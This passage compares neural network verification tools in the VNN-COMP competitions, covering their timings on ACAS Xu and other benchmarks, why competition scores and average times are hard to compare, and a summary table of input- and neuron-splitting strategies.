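A tool with a lower overall score may still be the fastest on a particular problem. nnenum came eleventh in 2026. It divides sets of inputs at the points where ReLUs switch, and it runs on ordinary processor cores. These are its times on two ACAS Xu instances, compared with PyRAT's:

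| Instance | nnenum | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| A network with property 1 | 77.5 s | 1.9 s |
| A network with property 3 | 0.24 s | 1.1 s |

Both networks have the same architecture, but property 1 covers a much larger input region. A larger region probably contains more unstable neurons, so nnenum has to follow more combinations of their states. A small region has few combinations, and following them exactly takes less time than setting up a large batch of bounds.

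Tools also differ in which problems they can solve. On the benchmark of provably robust image networks, Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a counterexample that every other tool missed, and alpha-beta-CROWN was the only tool to prove two properties, which took 298 and 481 seconds. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, each solved many instances on fully connected networks that the other did not.

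Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with Marabou and Neurify. They calculated how many queries a user could solve by running several verifiers and taking the first answer. The different versions of Marabou solved significantly more queries together with Neurify than without it. Running two verifiers side by side and stopping both at the first verdict takes at most twice the computing time of the faster one, so running both is worthwhile whenever nobody knows in advance which will be faster.

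A large lead on one benchmark can also come from incorrect proofs. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the competition's vision transformers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with a counterexample that an attack could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten results on other benchmarks. Its method may be much better on transformers, but the competition could not have detected most mistakes on this benchmark.

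### What makes the figures hard to compare

The competition gives teams a choice of machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor, while another has 32 cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. PyRAT used the first in 2025 and the second in 2026, so a change in its results could come from the machine as well as the software.

Scores also reflect little about speed, because a tool receives the same ten points whether it takes one second or the full time limit. On ACAS Xu, the sampling tool SobolBox usually took over a minute to reach a verdict that PyRAT reached in one or two seconds. The published times also exclude each tool's start-up time, which was 7.5 seconds for PyRAT and 1 second for CORA. For the 45 instances of property 1, starting PyRAT separately each time would add more than five minutes to its 73 seconds. This overhead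 matters for thousands of short proofs but not for a long one.

Average times are misleading if they include only solved cases. In the 2020 digit tests, input splitting averaged 414 seconds per solved query and ordinary Marabou averaged 442, but input splitting solved 54 fewer queries. If every unsolved query is counted as a full hour, input splitting is slower, averaging 2,570 seconds compared with 2,011 for ordinary Marabou. Input splitting also used eight cores for that time.

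Ranking tools by total time is misleading when they prove different numbers of properties. *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, a page on the benchmark website Wizwand, puts CORA first with a total time of 22.88 seconds, although it proved only two properties. alpha-beta-CROWN proved 194 but appears near the bottom because it took 1,581 seconds.

Cell counts have a similar problem because they don't include the time spent on each cell. Complete clipping halved the number of cells on nn4sys but took 80% longer. Some papers count only the cells in the final partition, while others also count every cell that the verifier bounded and then split.

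Tuning makes it harder to tell how a tool would perform on a new problem. Competitors choose their own settings, often separately for each benchmark. Wu and colleagues chose theirs by testing combinations on a small subset of the benchmarks. The NeuralSAT team says its tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the comparison. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. For three of the image benchmarks, the team removed properties that a single pass of linear relaxation could prove. The remaining properties are more useful for testing splitting, but they make ordinary image problems seem to need it more often than they do. SuperSimple, for example, proved none of the remaining CIFAR-100 properties.

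A few wrong answers can change the overall ranking. On sentence classification, NeuralSAT solved 963 of 1,080 instances, but 86 incorrect results or missing counterexamples reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. Without those deductions, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT overall. The penalty is reasonable for tools meant to provide proofs, but the total score therefore combines reliability with search speed.

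### Summary of the strategies

| Strategy | Where it works | What drives its cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | Few inputs and similar difficulty everywhere | The cell width needed in the hardest region, and the number of inputs | Sound, but returns "unknown" if the cells are too large |
| Adaptive input splitting | Few inputs and uneven difficulty | The number of inputs, small margins and loose bounds | Sound; finishes if the margin is positive and every side keeps shrinking |
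| Neuron splitting | Many inputs and a manageable number of unstable neurons | The number of unstable neurons and loose bounds | Sound; complete for piecewise-linear networks if the final linear problems have exact solutions |
| Mixed input and neuron splitting | Problems of different sizes, or controllers where a few neurons cause most of the error | The tree that results, plus the time needed to compare the two kinds of cut | Sound; complete for piecewise-linear networks if the search eventually fixes every unstable neuron and solves the rest exactly |
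| Input splitting with a complete solver in each cell | Few inputs and many processors | Repeated time-outs and the hardest cells | Sound and complete if the solver is |
| Several verifiers side by side | Varied problems, when the best tool is unknown | Extra hardware for every additional verifier | The guarantee of whichever verifier gives the verdict |
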